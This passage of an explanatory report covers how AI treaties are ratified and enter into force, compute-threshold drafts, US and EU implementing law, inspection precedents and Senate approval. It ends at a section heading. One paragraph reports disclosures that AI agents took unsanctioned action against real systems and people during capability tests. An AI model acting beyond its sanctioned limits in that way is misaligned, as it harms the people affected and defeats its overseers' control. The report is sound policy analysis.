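# How international agreements on AI are ratified, brought into force and revised

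## The steps from a signed text to a binding agreement

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Governments have long used treaties to limit weapons, regulate trade and protect the environment. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published several proposals for treaties on artificial intelligence (AI), most of them about how companies train and release the most capable general-purpose models. Only one binding treaty on AI exists so far, the Council of Europe's framework convention of 2024.

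A treaty usually does not bind any state on the day governments sign it. Each state has to approve the text under its own constitution and then formally tell the other states that it consents to be bound. Even then, the treaty may not take effect until enough other states have done the same. Most of the rules for this process are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties. These rules apply whatever title the negotiators choose, so an AI "accord" or "protocol" is a treaty if it is a written agreement between states governed by international law.

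### From negotiation to signature

Negotiators need authority to speak for their state. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister has it automatically, while other delegates generally carry a document, known as full powers, that names them and the treaty. The negotiating states then adopt the text, which settles its wording. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, adoption requires the consent of every state that helped draw up the text. At an international conference, however, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. A state that loses such a vote can decline to join the treaty.

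A few clauses take effect as soon as the states adopt the text, because the rest of the treaty cannot begin without them. These clauses cover how states consent, what reservations they may make and when the treaty starts. A cap on training runs would not apply until the treaty starts.

The next step is signature. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a practical guide by the organisation's lawyers, distinguishes two forms. With a simple signature, a state endorses the text and indicates that it intends to seek approval, but takes on none of the treaty's positive obligations. A definitive signature binds the state at once, and is common in treaties between two states but rare in treaties with more parties. Under international law, an AI agreement between the United States and China alone could therefore bind both on the day of signing. Whether either government could sign on those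 terms depends on its own law.

### Domestic approval, ratification and deposit

Domestic approval covers the steps that a state's own law requires before its government may commit it to a treaty. Ratification is an act between states, by which the government declares the state's consent to the treaty. The *Treaty Handbook* explicitly warns against confusing the two, as newspapers do when they report that a parliament has ratified a treaty it has only approved. If a legislature approves an AI treaty in March and the foreign minister sends off the ratification in December, the state has only a signatory's obligations toward the other states in the months between. Treaties generally set no deadline for sending the ratification.

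A government may also ratify a treaty without the approval its constitution requires. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, the state can escape the treaty on that ground only if the violation concerned a rule of fundamental importance and was manifest, meaning obvious to any other state acting normally and in good faith. A party also cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. A government therefore risks a breach as soon as the treaty binds it if it ratifies before its legislature has passed implementing legislation, the domestic law that gives treaty duties effect against companies and people. The gap between signature and ratification exists partly to leave time for that legislation.

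The instrument of ratification is a short document that identifies the treaty and unambiguously declares that the state will observe it. The head of state, head of government or foreign minister normally signs it. In a treaty with many parties, the instrument takes effect when the state deposits it with the depositary, the state or organisation that the negotiators chose to look after the treaty. The depositary keeps the original text, checks the form of incoming documents, informs the other states and announces when enough instruments have arrived for the treaty to enter into force. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 multilateral treaties, according to the *Treaty Handbook*. In a treaty between two states, the parties can exchange instruments directly, without a depositary.

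A state that never signed can usually join by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases allowed accession from the day after the period for signature closed, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows it only from the day after the treaty enters into force. If two powers concluded an AI treaty first and others joined later, the opening date for accession would determine how early the others could commit themselves. Some treaties instead use the terms "acceptance" or "approval", which have the same legal effect as ratification. Some states use these forms when their constitutions do not require the head of state to ratify, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization's *Treaty Terminology Glossary*.

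A state that wants to join a treaty without accepting every provision in full can make a reservation, a statement by which it purports to exclude or change the legal effect of a provision as applied to itself. An interpretative declaration only sets out how the state reads the text. A statement that purports to change a provision's legal effect is a reservation whatever the state calls it. For example, if a treaty opened all large data centres to inspection, a state that declared it "understood" this to leave out military ones would be making a reservation. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may make reservations unless the treaty rules them out or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. Reservations are also reciprocal, so a state that excluded its own military data centres from inspection could not insist on inspecting those of its partners.

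A stricter rule applies to treaties among a few states where each consents only because the whole text will apply to all of them. Every party must then accept a reservation. An AI agreement whose parties give up large training runs because their rivals do the same would probably fall under this rule, but drafters could remove the doubt by prohibiting reservations, as the International Criminal Court's statute does.

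A state that ratifies a treaty becomes a party, and has to perform the treaty, only once the treaty is in force. The treaty normally sets the condition for its entry into force. If it does not, and the states have agreed nothing else, all the negotiating states must consent first. The Vienna Convention required thirty-five ratifications or accessions, followed by a thirty-day wait. Its negotiators finished in May 1969, and it entered into force on 27 January 1980, ten years and eight months later.

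The next step is implementation, which would take most of the work for an AI agreement because treaties bind states, while companies do most of the model training. A state that promises to cap training runs would have to make its companies comply with the cap.

### What a signatory owes in the meantime

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Article 18 prescribes no form for doing so, but written notice to the depositary is the obvious way. A state that has ratified and is waiting for others to do so has the same duty, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". Article 18 does not set a number of years for this.

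It is uncertain how far the duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it enters into force would restrain AI development. A state that signs a reporting treaty but reports nothing before entry into force has not defeated the treaty's purpose, because it can start reporting later. But if a treaty bans ever creating a certain kind of system, a signatory that builds the system before entry into force leaves the treaty with nothing to prevent. A case between these two is probably more likely, in which a government lets its companies finish very large training runs before a cap takes effect. This arguably makes the cap meaningless. But the cap would still govern every later run, and under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, treaties do not normally apply to acts completed before they entered into force. This second argument seems stronger for a single run than for a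 deliberate rush to train systems before the cap.

### What AI agreements would require

Engineers measure the computation used to train a model, or "compute", in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of FLOP above which a rule applies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most start from such a threshold. More compute tends to go with more capability, and governments can count chips because they are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain.

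The least demanding kind of commitment is reporting. A state would agree, for example, to make any developer on its territory report a training run above the threshold, along with the code, the data and the estimated FLOP. Domestic rules have come close to this. President Biden's executive order on AI set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as carrying systemic risk.

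Evaluation access goes further, because the state must ensure that outsiders get access. They might test a model as an ordinary user would, or they might need its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and permission to retrain it. They might also need to enter the data centre to check what the chips are doing. Few legislatures have required such access. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that, of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, none outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

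Under a release commitment, a state would make a developer withhold a model until it passes a test, such as one showing that the model cannot help a layperson make a biological weapon. This would be hard to apply because small changes to the wording of a test question can shift the results. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has stated that evaluations cannot at present certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous outside the test. Negotiators would therefore have to settle which result blocks a release and whether the developer or the regulator carries the burden of proof.

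### Two draft agreements

Two published drafts combine these commitments at different strengths. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty article by article. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. The paper defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human cognition that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join.

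The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. It also requires approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP. These limits are low compared with the compute used to train existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft estimates that about thirty models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones at that scale.

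To make the ban checkable, states would have to move every cluster of chips with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors (roughly $500,000 worth in 2025) into registered, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At half that rate, which is realistic, they would need around four years to reach the ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but only about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22. The cluster rule therefore makes the ban much harder to evade than the monitoring threshold.

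The rest of the draft is just as demanding. A technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards and could pause a training run it found alarming, and parties could request inspections of covered facilities at short notice. States would restrict research into better training methods. If a state or group kept trying to build superintelligence, the parties could impose sanctions and escalate to cyber or military action. Separate articles cover revision and withdrawal. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist today. They expect governments to approach it in stages, if at all.

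Scholefield and colleagues proposed a milder, "conditional" treaty in March 2025, under which development above a compute threshold could continue under close oversight. Auditors would examine the models, the developer's information security and its internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies like the British one, would have authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Regulatory thresholds in the proposals they reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, so states that agree to have a threshold would still have most of the negotiating to do.

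A legislature that ratified the MIRI draft would be agreeing to shut down the AI industry's most ambitious work, while one that ratified the conditional treaty would be agreeing to give foreign or international auditors a say in that work. Some researchers doubt that either is feasible soon. Scholefield and colleagues cite Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, who point to the "painstaking process" of negotiating and ratifying a treaty and prefer to build on non-binding instruments and existing institutions.

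### Why the wait matters more for AI

The Vienna Convention took more than ten years to reach the thirty-five ratifications or accessions it needed, and the delay did not make its rules less usable. A compute threshold would become outdated over such a delay. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. If that held, a training run of 10^24 FLOP three years after signature would produce a model as capable as one that required 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP on the day of signing. The limit on cluster size would have to shrink at the same pace to give the same protection. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall to fewer than two after two years and to about 0.6 of one chip after three, which a handful of home computers could match.

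The average also doesn't show sudden jumps in progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone contributed about two years' worth of this progress. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow the trend, but they would not bind anyone while states were still ratifying.

The date of entry into force also determines which models are exempt from the ban. In the MIRI draft, any model that exists on that date is lawful, and only its further training falls under the 10^23 limit. Each month of delay gives developers more time to finish more powerful models before the agreement takes effect, and a reason to do so quickly.

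Evaluation clauses can also become outdated while a treaty awaits ratification. In July 2026, according to Schwab and colleagues, the UK institute and two leading developers each disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A state that had signed an evaluation-access treaty in March 2025 and was still waiting for its parliament to approve it would by then have faced the new question of who is responsible for harm a model causes during testing.

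Negotiators could reopen the text before it enters into force, but a legislature that had already approved a threshold of 10^24 might have to vote again if the number changed. The technical body meant to keep the MIRI draft's thresholds up to date could not revise them at this stage, because without an interim arrangement it would not exist until the treaty was in force.

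## What reporting, evaluation and release rules require of domestic law

When the United States agrees to limit its intercontinental missiles, it restrains only itself. The government owns the missiles and the sites where inspectors count them, so few people outside government have grounds to object in court. An AI agreement would mostly restrain companies, which own the chips and the models. In the Clinton years, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised plans to enforce the treaty that bans biological weapons. It argued that, unlike missile limits, a treaty that covers private parties threatens rights to privacy and intellectual property.

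A government usually needs to pass implementing legislation before a treaty can bind companies. Some treaties are "self-executing", meaning that they take effect directly as domestic law. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a treaty that is not self-executing binds the United States internationally, but that US courts cannot enforce it until Congress passes a statute. The Court also held that the president could not make up for the missing statute by ordering Texas to comply. Even a self-executing treaty probably cannot create a crime or spend federal money on its own. An AI treaty with penalties for companies would therefore need the Senate's consent and an ordinary statute passed by both houses. The treaty's commitments would determine what that statute must contain and how well it would survive in court.

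### Compute reporting

For about a year the United States had a compute-reporting requirement without any new statute. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The scheme started in January 2024, as Boak (2024) described in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. Developers above the order's 10^26 FLOP threshold had to report their training plans, their security measures for the weights and their safety test results. Owners of computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second had to report where the clusters were. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked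 the order on 20 January 2025.

The Act's information powers outlasted the order, so a president could in principle use them again to carry out a treaty, but they would be a weak legal basis. A later president could revoke the new order as easily as Trump revoked the old one, and the United States would then be in breach. The Act also restricts the disclosure of confidential information that companies hand over, while a treaty on reporting would presumably require the government to share some of it with other states. A company could also argue that Congress meant the power for studying defence supply, not for supervising commercial AI. Since 2024 federal courts have decided such questions without deferring to the agency's reading of the law.

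A treaty might also reach many more people than the order did. Only a handful of companies had anything to report under the order, whose cluster threshold was about six thousand times the size of the sixteen-chip clusters that the MIRI draft would bring under monitoring. At sixteen chips, universities and small firms would also have to register, and they would lobby Congress about it.

Federal law requires much less. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary, and officials cannot use it to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In September, six technology companies signed a one-page accord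 with the White House that promised audits and outside evaluations. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes these promises as voluntary too.

A White House task force declared in the autumn of 2026 that reporting AI security incidents is mandatory. The statement comes third-hand, from UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relayed other outlets. The article noted that nobody had specified how the government would monitor compliance or punish failures. Without a statute, the government would find it hard to enforce such a declaration against a company that refused to report.

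California has gone further than the federal government. Its Senate Bill 53 of 2025 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, according to Schwab and colleagues, imposes duties tied to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Developers must report such incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish their safety frameworks. The law does not require developers to give notice of each large training run before it begins, which is the information a treaty with a compute threshold would need most.

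The EU is closer to having the necessary law. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. If a treaty set its reporting threshold at or above that level, the EU would need little new law to collect the reports, though it might need some to pass them on. But the Act governs models destined for the EU market and excludes military ones, so it would not cover a model that a company trained in Europe purely for a defence ministry. Nor would it require notification of the many training runs between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP that the MIRI draft covers. Most other jurisdictions have even less law to build on. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found in their twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, are in binding law.

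American courts are unlikely to strike down a requirement to report confidentially to a regulator, because businesses file such reports routinely. A requirement to publish opinions is more vulnerable to legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech, because it probably compelled them to speak. A treaty that required developers to report FLOP counts and chip locations would be easier to defend in court than one that made them publicly assess how dangerous their models are.

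### Searches and evaluation access

The EU also has more law on evaluation access than the United States. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, appoint experts to help, and demand access to a model, including its source code. A treaty that sent foreign inspectors into European data centres would probably need further legislation. According to Schwab and colleagues, most of the evaluation bodies that other governments have set up can test models but cannot act on what they find.

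No general federal statute gives the American government comparable access, and a new one would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The amendment protects business premises, although less strongly than homes. Officials usually need a warrant unless the owner consents. For a criminal search warrant, they must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. For an administrative warrant, they may only need to show that they chose the site under reasonable, neutral standards, such as by drawing it at random from a list. Routine AI evaluations would have to rely on administrative warrants because they would check companies that are not suspected of wrongdoing.

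Congress has twice passed laws to let international inspectors into private American sites, first for chemicals and then for nuclear technology.

### How Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and lets an international organisation inspect the chemical industry. The organisation's inspectors routinely visit plants declared as having certain chemicals. A state that suspects a violation can also request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not.

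Before the Senate voted, the Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996) defended this system to a Senate subcommittee. The department expected most companies to consent, partly because the chemical industry supported the treaty. If a company refused, the department argued, an administrative warrant would be enough for a declared plant, because chemical makers already worked under four major environmental laws and could expect less privacy than most businesses. At undeclared sites, officials might need a criminal warrant.

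Sometimes the evidence would be too weak for a criminal warrant, and the inspection could not go ahead. The department maintained that the United States would still be complying with the Convention, because the text lets a host government take account of its constitutional obligations on searches and property. This clause is an important precedent for AI agreements because, without it, a judge who correctly refused a warrant could put the country in breach.

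The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and it entered into force the same month. Congress did not pass the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* until 21 October of that year. For eighteen months, the government was obliged to give other states access to American chemical plants but had no dedicated statute for compelling plants to grant it. In June 1999, an executive order gave the Commerce Department authority to obtain certain warrants.

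By then Congress had narrowed the inspections considerably. *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, which contains the Act's inspection rules, lets an owner refuse entry "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials must give a judge a sworn statement of how the inspectors selected the site, what they want to see and when they will start and finish. For some classes of chemical, they must also show that the visit will not bring the national total above twenty in a year. They need a criminal warrant for any challenge inspection without consent. The final law was stricter than the system the Justice Department had defended, under which it thought an administrative warrant would be enough for challenge inspections at declared plants.

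Inspectors may not examine research, pricing or patent data unless the Convention requires it, and no sample may leave the country for analysis. The president can also refuse an inspection of any American facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The Convention gives the host state no such veto over challenge inspections, so a president who refused one on these grounds could break the treaty while complying with American law.

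Companies also worried that their secrets would be stolen, so Congress made the United States government liable for such theft. A company that believes an inspector has taken or leaked proprietary information can sue the government. Once the company presents a credible initial case, the government has to disprove the claim and cannot plead immunity. The Act imposes sanctions for at least ten years on an inspector whose conduct caused the government to lose such a case. It also forbids agencies to make anyone give up constitutional rights in exchange for a federal contract or benefit, so agencies cannot use contracts or benefits to obtain consent to inspections.

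Much of this would carry over to AI. Testers could work on American premises, as chemical analysts do, without taking a model's weights abroad. The exclusion of research data would be a serious obstacle, however, because an AI inspector would most want to see code, training logs and experimental results. A leak would also do more damage, because anyone with enough chips can run a copy of the weights, while someone who steals a chemical formula still needs a factory. Congress might hesitate to insure companies against losses from such a leak.

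The legal argument is weaker too. The Justice Department could point to decades of environmental regulation, but AI developers have no comparable regulatory history. Officials can sometimes inspect "closely regulated" industries without a warrant, but in 2015 the Supreme Court noted that it had put only four in that class: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. An AI statute would probably have to set its own inspection standards and let companies contest a demand before a judge.

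Duration is another difficulty, because chemical warrants have start and end dates. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first, because they expect robust verification to need it. A series of short warrants would not provide continuous access. Congress could instead require large data centres to hold a licence and make the inspectors' presence a condition of it. The United States already stations federal inspectors permanently at commercial nuclear power plants. For data centres, however, Congress would have to create a licensing system from nothing, which would require a much larger piece of legislation than the chemical weapons law.

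### How the United States implemented the Additional Protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how much Iraq had hidden from it, its member states agreed on a model Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The United States signed its own version in 1998 and brought it into force more than ten years later.

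| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 12 June 1998 | – |
| President sends it to the Senate | 9 May 2002 | 3 years 11 months |
| Senate gives consent | 31 March 2004 | 1 year 11 months |
| Implementing act becomes law | 18 December 2006 | 2 years 9 months |
| President signs the ratification | 30 December 2008 | 2 years |
| Entry into force | 6 January 2009 | 1 week |

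Most of the time passed before and after the Senate considered the protocol. Almost four years went by before a president submitted the text. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) records a committee vote of 19 to 0 in favour, and the Congressional Record's *Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency Regarding Safeguards* (2004) shows the majority leader asking for an immediate vote in the full chamber. After the Senate consented, legislation and regulations took another four years and nine months.

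The administration sent the Senate its proposed legislation in November 2003, four months before the vote, but Congress took three years to pass a version, so an earlier draft bill would not have solved this. The legislation passed as the second half of a law about nuclear trade with India, the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006*. Crail's *U.S. Ratifies Additional Protocol* explains that five departments and the nuclear regulator then had to write procedures because the Senate had asked the president to certify that sensitive sites would be protected. Officials had assessed ten sites for vulnerability in 1999 and 2000, but they had to revisit that work because its assumptions were out of date by 2004.

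The order was the reverse of that in the chemical weapons case. The protocol could start only when Washington notified the IAEA that it had met its domestic requirements, and it took effect when the American ambassador delivered that notice, according to the IAEA's *US Additional Protocol Enters into Force*. The United States therefore had the power to comply by the time it was bound, but it was not bound for a decade. Countries making an AI agreement would face the same choice between risking an early breach and starting late.

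The 2006 act resembles the chemical weapons law. Officials must seek the owner's consent or obtain an administrative warrant. When the protocol allows two hours' notice or less, they may enter without either, as far as the Fourth Amendment permits. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an inspection faces civil penalties of up to $25,000 for each violation and up to five years in prison. Congress also barred staff of the environmental and workplace safety agencies from accompanying inspectors to private sites, presumably so that nuclear inspections would not lead to fines for unrelated violations.

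The most important limit is the protocol's own national security exclusion, which lets the United States withhold any activity, place or information with direct national security significance. Linton Brooks, who ran the nuclear weapons agency, told the Senate committee that the United States could invoke the exclusion without explanation and that the IAEA had no right to question it. Where the exclusion does not apply, inspectors may still be limited to "managed access", which can mean that equipment is covered, doors are closed and computers are switched off.

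Other countries could tolerate this exclusion because the United States is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and had no duty to accept inspections. It joined to show states without nuclear weapons that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage, and the Senate committee acknowledged that the IAEA would have little to discover there. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be different because its main purpose would be to check what happens inside those two countries. Leading AI developers also sell to defence and intelligence agencies, so an exclusion as broad as the nuclear one would let either government hide the training runs that the other most wanted to see. A narrower exclusion, such as one limited to buildings that each side had listed in advance, would be more useful, but it would be harder to persuade the defence ministries to accept it.

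### Release rules and free speech

EU regulators can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but preventing its developer from publishing it anywhere in the world is a different power. In the United States, the First Amendment is the main obstacle to a publication ban.

The closest cases concern encryption. In the 1990s the American government treated encryption software as a weapon, and people needed an export licence to post it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued to publish a program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him in Bernstein v. Department of Justice. It held that source code can be expression, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. It also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication, because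 they gave officials too much discretion and allowed too little court review. The court later withdrew the ruling and agreed to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, and the case ended without a final ruling on these questions.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a ruling that still stands, Junger v. Daley (2000), in which another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. The court added that because code also makes computers do things, the government may regulate that function if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than it needs to.

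Whether model weights would get the same protection is uncertain. Researchers publish weights to share their results and let others check them, which resembles what Bernstein and Junger wanted to do. But nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers, and most people download weights to run the model. This argument against protection seems much stronger for a law aimed at tested capabilities, such as help with making a biological weapon, than for one that also stopped scientists from publishing papers about how to train models.

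The MIRI draft includes restrictions of that kind on research, and they are probably its most vulnerable part in an American court. In the one nuclear precedent, a federal judge in 1979 temporarily stopped The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the ban was lawful. A cap on training runs is easier to defend, because it limits what companies do with their machines and does not depend on what anyone publishes. Barring a company from offering a model through its own paid service also looks more like ordinary product regulation than a ban on posting weights does.

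A treaty cannot remove these limits. An American agreement with Britain allowed United States military courts to try the families of soldiers stationed there, and one such court convicted Clarice Covert, without a jury, of murdering her husband. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in Reid v. Covert (1957). Justice Black wrote in the lead opinion that an agreement with another country cannot free Congress or the president from the Constitution. So if the First Amendment forbids a release ban in an ordinary statute, it also forbids one in a statute that implements a treaty.

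The treaty would still bind the United States internationally after such a ruling. To reduce the danger, drafters could copy the constitutional clause from the Chemical Weapons Convention, though other parties might fear that an American court would then excuse the United States from the treaty's central promise. Drafters could also make the release test less like the encryption licences by including published criteria, a short deadline for the regulator and quick review by a judge. The criteria would be hard to write at present because it is difficult to prove that a model is safe.

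### Federal power and the state AI laws

It was once unclear whether a treaty could cover matters reserved to the American states. Congress passed a law protecting migratory birds in 1913, and lower courts struck it down as beyond federal power. The government then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the same birds, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri challenged the new law, but the Supreme Court upheld it in Missouri v. Holland (1920), ruling that Congress may pass laws necessary to implement a valid treaty, even if it might have lacked the power to pass them without one.

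Bond v. United States (2014) narrowed this in practice. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act. The Supreme Court reversed her conviction because Congress had not clearly shown that it wanted the Act to cover such a local assault. The majority did not revisit Missouri v. Holland, although three justices would have held the prosecution unconstitutional.

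These cases should matter less for large AI developers than they first appear to. Training a commercial model with chips and customers in many states is interstate business, which Congress can regulate without a treaty. The risk is greater if a treaty covers small users, such as a hobbyist or a university laboratory with seventeen chips, and Congress would be wise to state explicitly in the statute that it applies to them. Congress also cannot order state officials to enforce a federal programme, so it would need a federal agency or volunteer states to carry out inspections.

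California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws. A valid treaty and the statute that implements it would override any state rule that conflicts with them. If the agreement sets only a minimum, as a reporting duty might, a stricter state law can remain in force, and a looser one would not excuse anyone from the federal duty. A state law would conflict with the agreement if it required companies to publish inspection results that the agreement required to be kept confidential.

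The political effect may be larger than the legal one, because any implementing bill would give Congress a new occasion to fight over whether federal law should displace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. A House draft of June 2026 proposed to displace state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers above 10^26 operations and would bar new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those subjects overlap heavily with what an AI treaty would cover. In November one sponsor proposed to let more protective state laws survive.

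Executive action has not settled the matter either. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but none of the administration's attempts is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes. By December 2026 there was still no comprehensive federal law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate that month in which an industry representative asked for one national standard, while Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that three years "is a lifetime in AI". Legislators on either side of that argument could hold up a treaty's implementing bill even if they did not object to the treaty itself.

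The table compares the three commitments in the United States and notes where EU law already goes further.

| Commitment | Existing authority | Legislation needed | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reporting | Defense Production Act, if a president uses it again; state incident reporting; in the EU, notification at 10^25 FLOP | A lasting duty to report training runs and clusters, with permission to share reports with other states | A court finds that an executive order exceeds the Defense Production Act |
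| Evaluation access | Voluntary testing; in the EU, the Commission's power to evaluate models | Inspection standards, warrants, penalties, protection of secrets and perhaps licences for data centres | Unreasonable searches and claims for leaked trade secrets |
| Model release | Voluntary review before launch; in the EU, power to restrict a model on the European market | A power to block release, with clear criteria, deadlines and court review | A court treats a ban on publishing weights as an unlawful restraint on speech |

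## Approval in the United States

The United States has four ways to make an agreement on AI with other governments. American lawyers use "treaty" only for agreements that go to the Senate under Article II of the Constitution. An Article II treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so thirty-four senators can defeat it if all hundred vote. The president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary law. A majority of either house can then defeat it, and in most cases forty-one senators can also block it by refusing to end debate.

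The president can also conclude a binding agreement without a new vote if the Constitution, an existing statute or an earlier treaty gives him the power. To stop him, Congress would have to pass a law, probably over his veto, or withhold the money to carry out the agreement. A non-binding instrument needs no approval from Congress because it creates no legal obligation.

Binding agreements that bypass the Senate's two-thirds vote are called executive agreements, and they are now the norm. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose summaries of the law influence judges, compared two periods in a draft chapter that appeared on The ALI Adviser in 2026. In its first fifty years under the Constitution, the government concluded 60 Article II treaties and 27 executive agreements, compared with 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. Even so, presidents seldom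 acted on their own authority. A study of the years 1946 to 1972 found that 88.3 percent of international agreements rested at least partly on a statute, and only 5.5 percent on the president's powers alone.

### An Article II treaty in the Senate

The process starts when the president sends the signed text to the Senate. The president has no deadline for doing this, and the IAEA's Additional Protocol took almost four years to get from signature to the Senate. The Senate refers the treaty to its Foreign Relations Committee, which can recommend approval, recommend rejection, send it on without a recommendation or ignore it. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that a treaty, unlike a bill, does not lapse when a two-year Congress ends. It stays with the committee until the Senate disposes of it or returns it to the president. If the committee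 has reported a treaty but the full Senate has not finished with it when the Congress ends, the committee has to start again.

A treaty can therefore fail without the Senate rejecting it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reached the Senate in 1994, and the Foreign Relations Committee endorsed it in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on it. Its supporters can keep trying because its rules have aged slowly, but a compute threshold in an AI treaty would be useless long before such a delay ended.

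The majority leader decides when the full Senate takes up a treaty. Senators may amend the text, but they usually agree to skip this step because other governments would have to accept the changes. They then debate a resolution of ratification, which gives the Senate's consent. Senators can attach reservations, understandings and other conditions to the resolution by simple majority, and only the final vote requires two-thirds. Fifty-one senators could therefore add a condition that loses the treaty support elsewhere. In an AI treaty, for example, they could forbid ratification until the president certifies that American intelligence can find any hidden data centre in China, which few presidents could honestly certify.

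The Senate's consent allows the president to ratify a treaty but does not oblige him to. President Taft abandoned arbitration treaties with Britain and France in 1912 because he disliked the Senate's changes to them.

### What it took to win two-thirds

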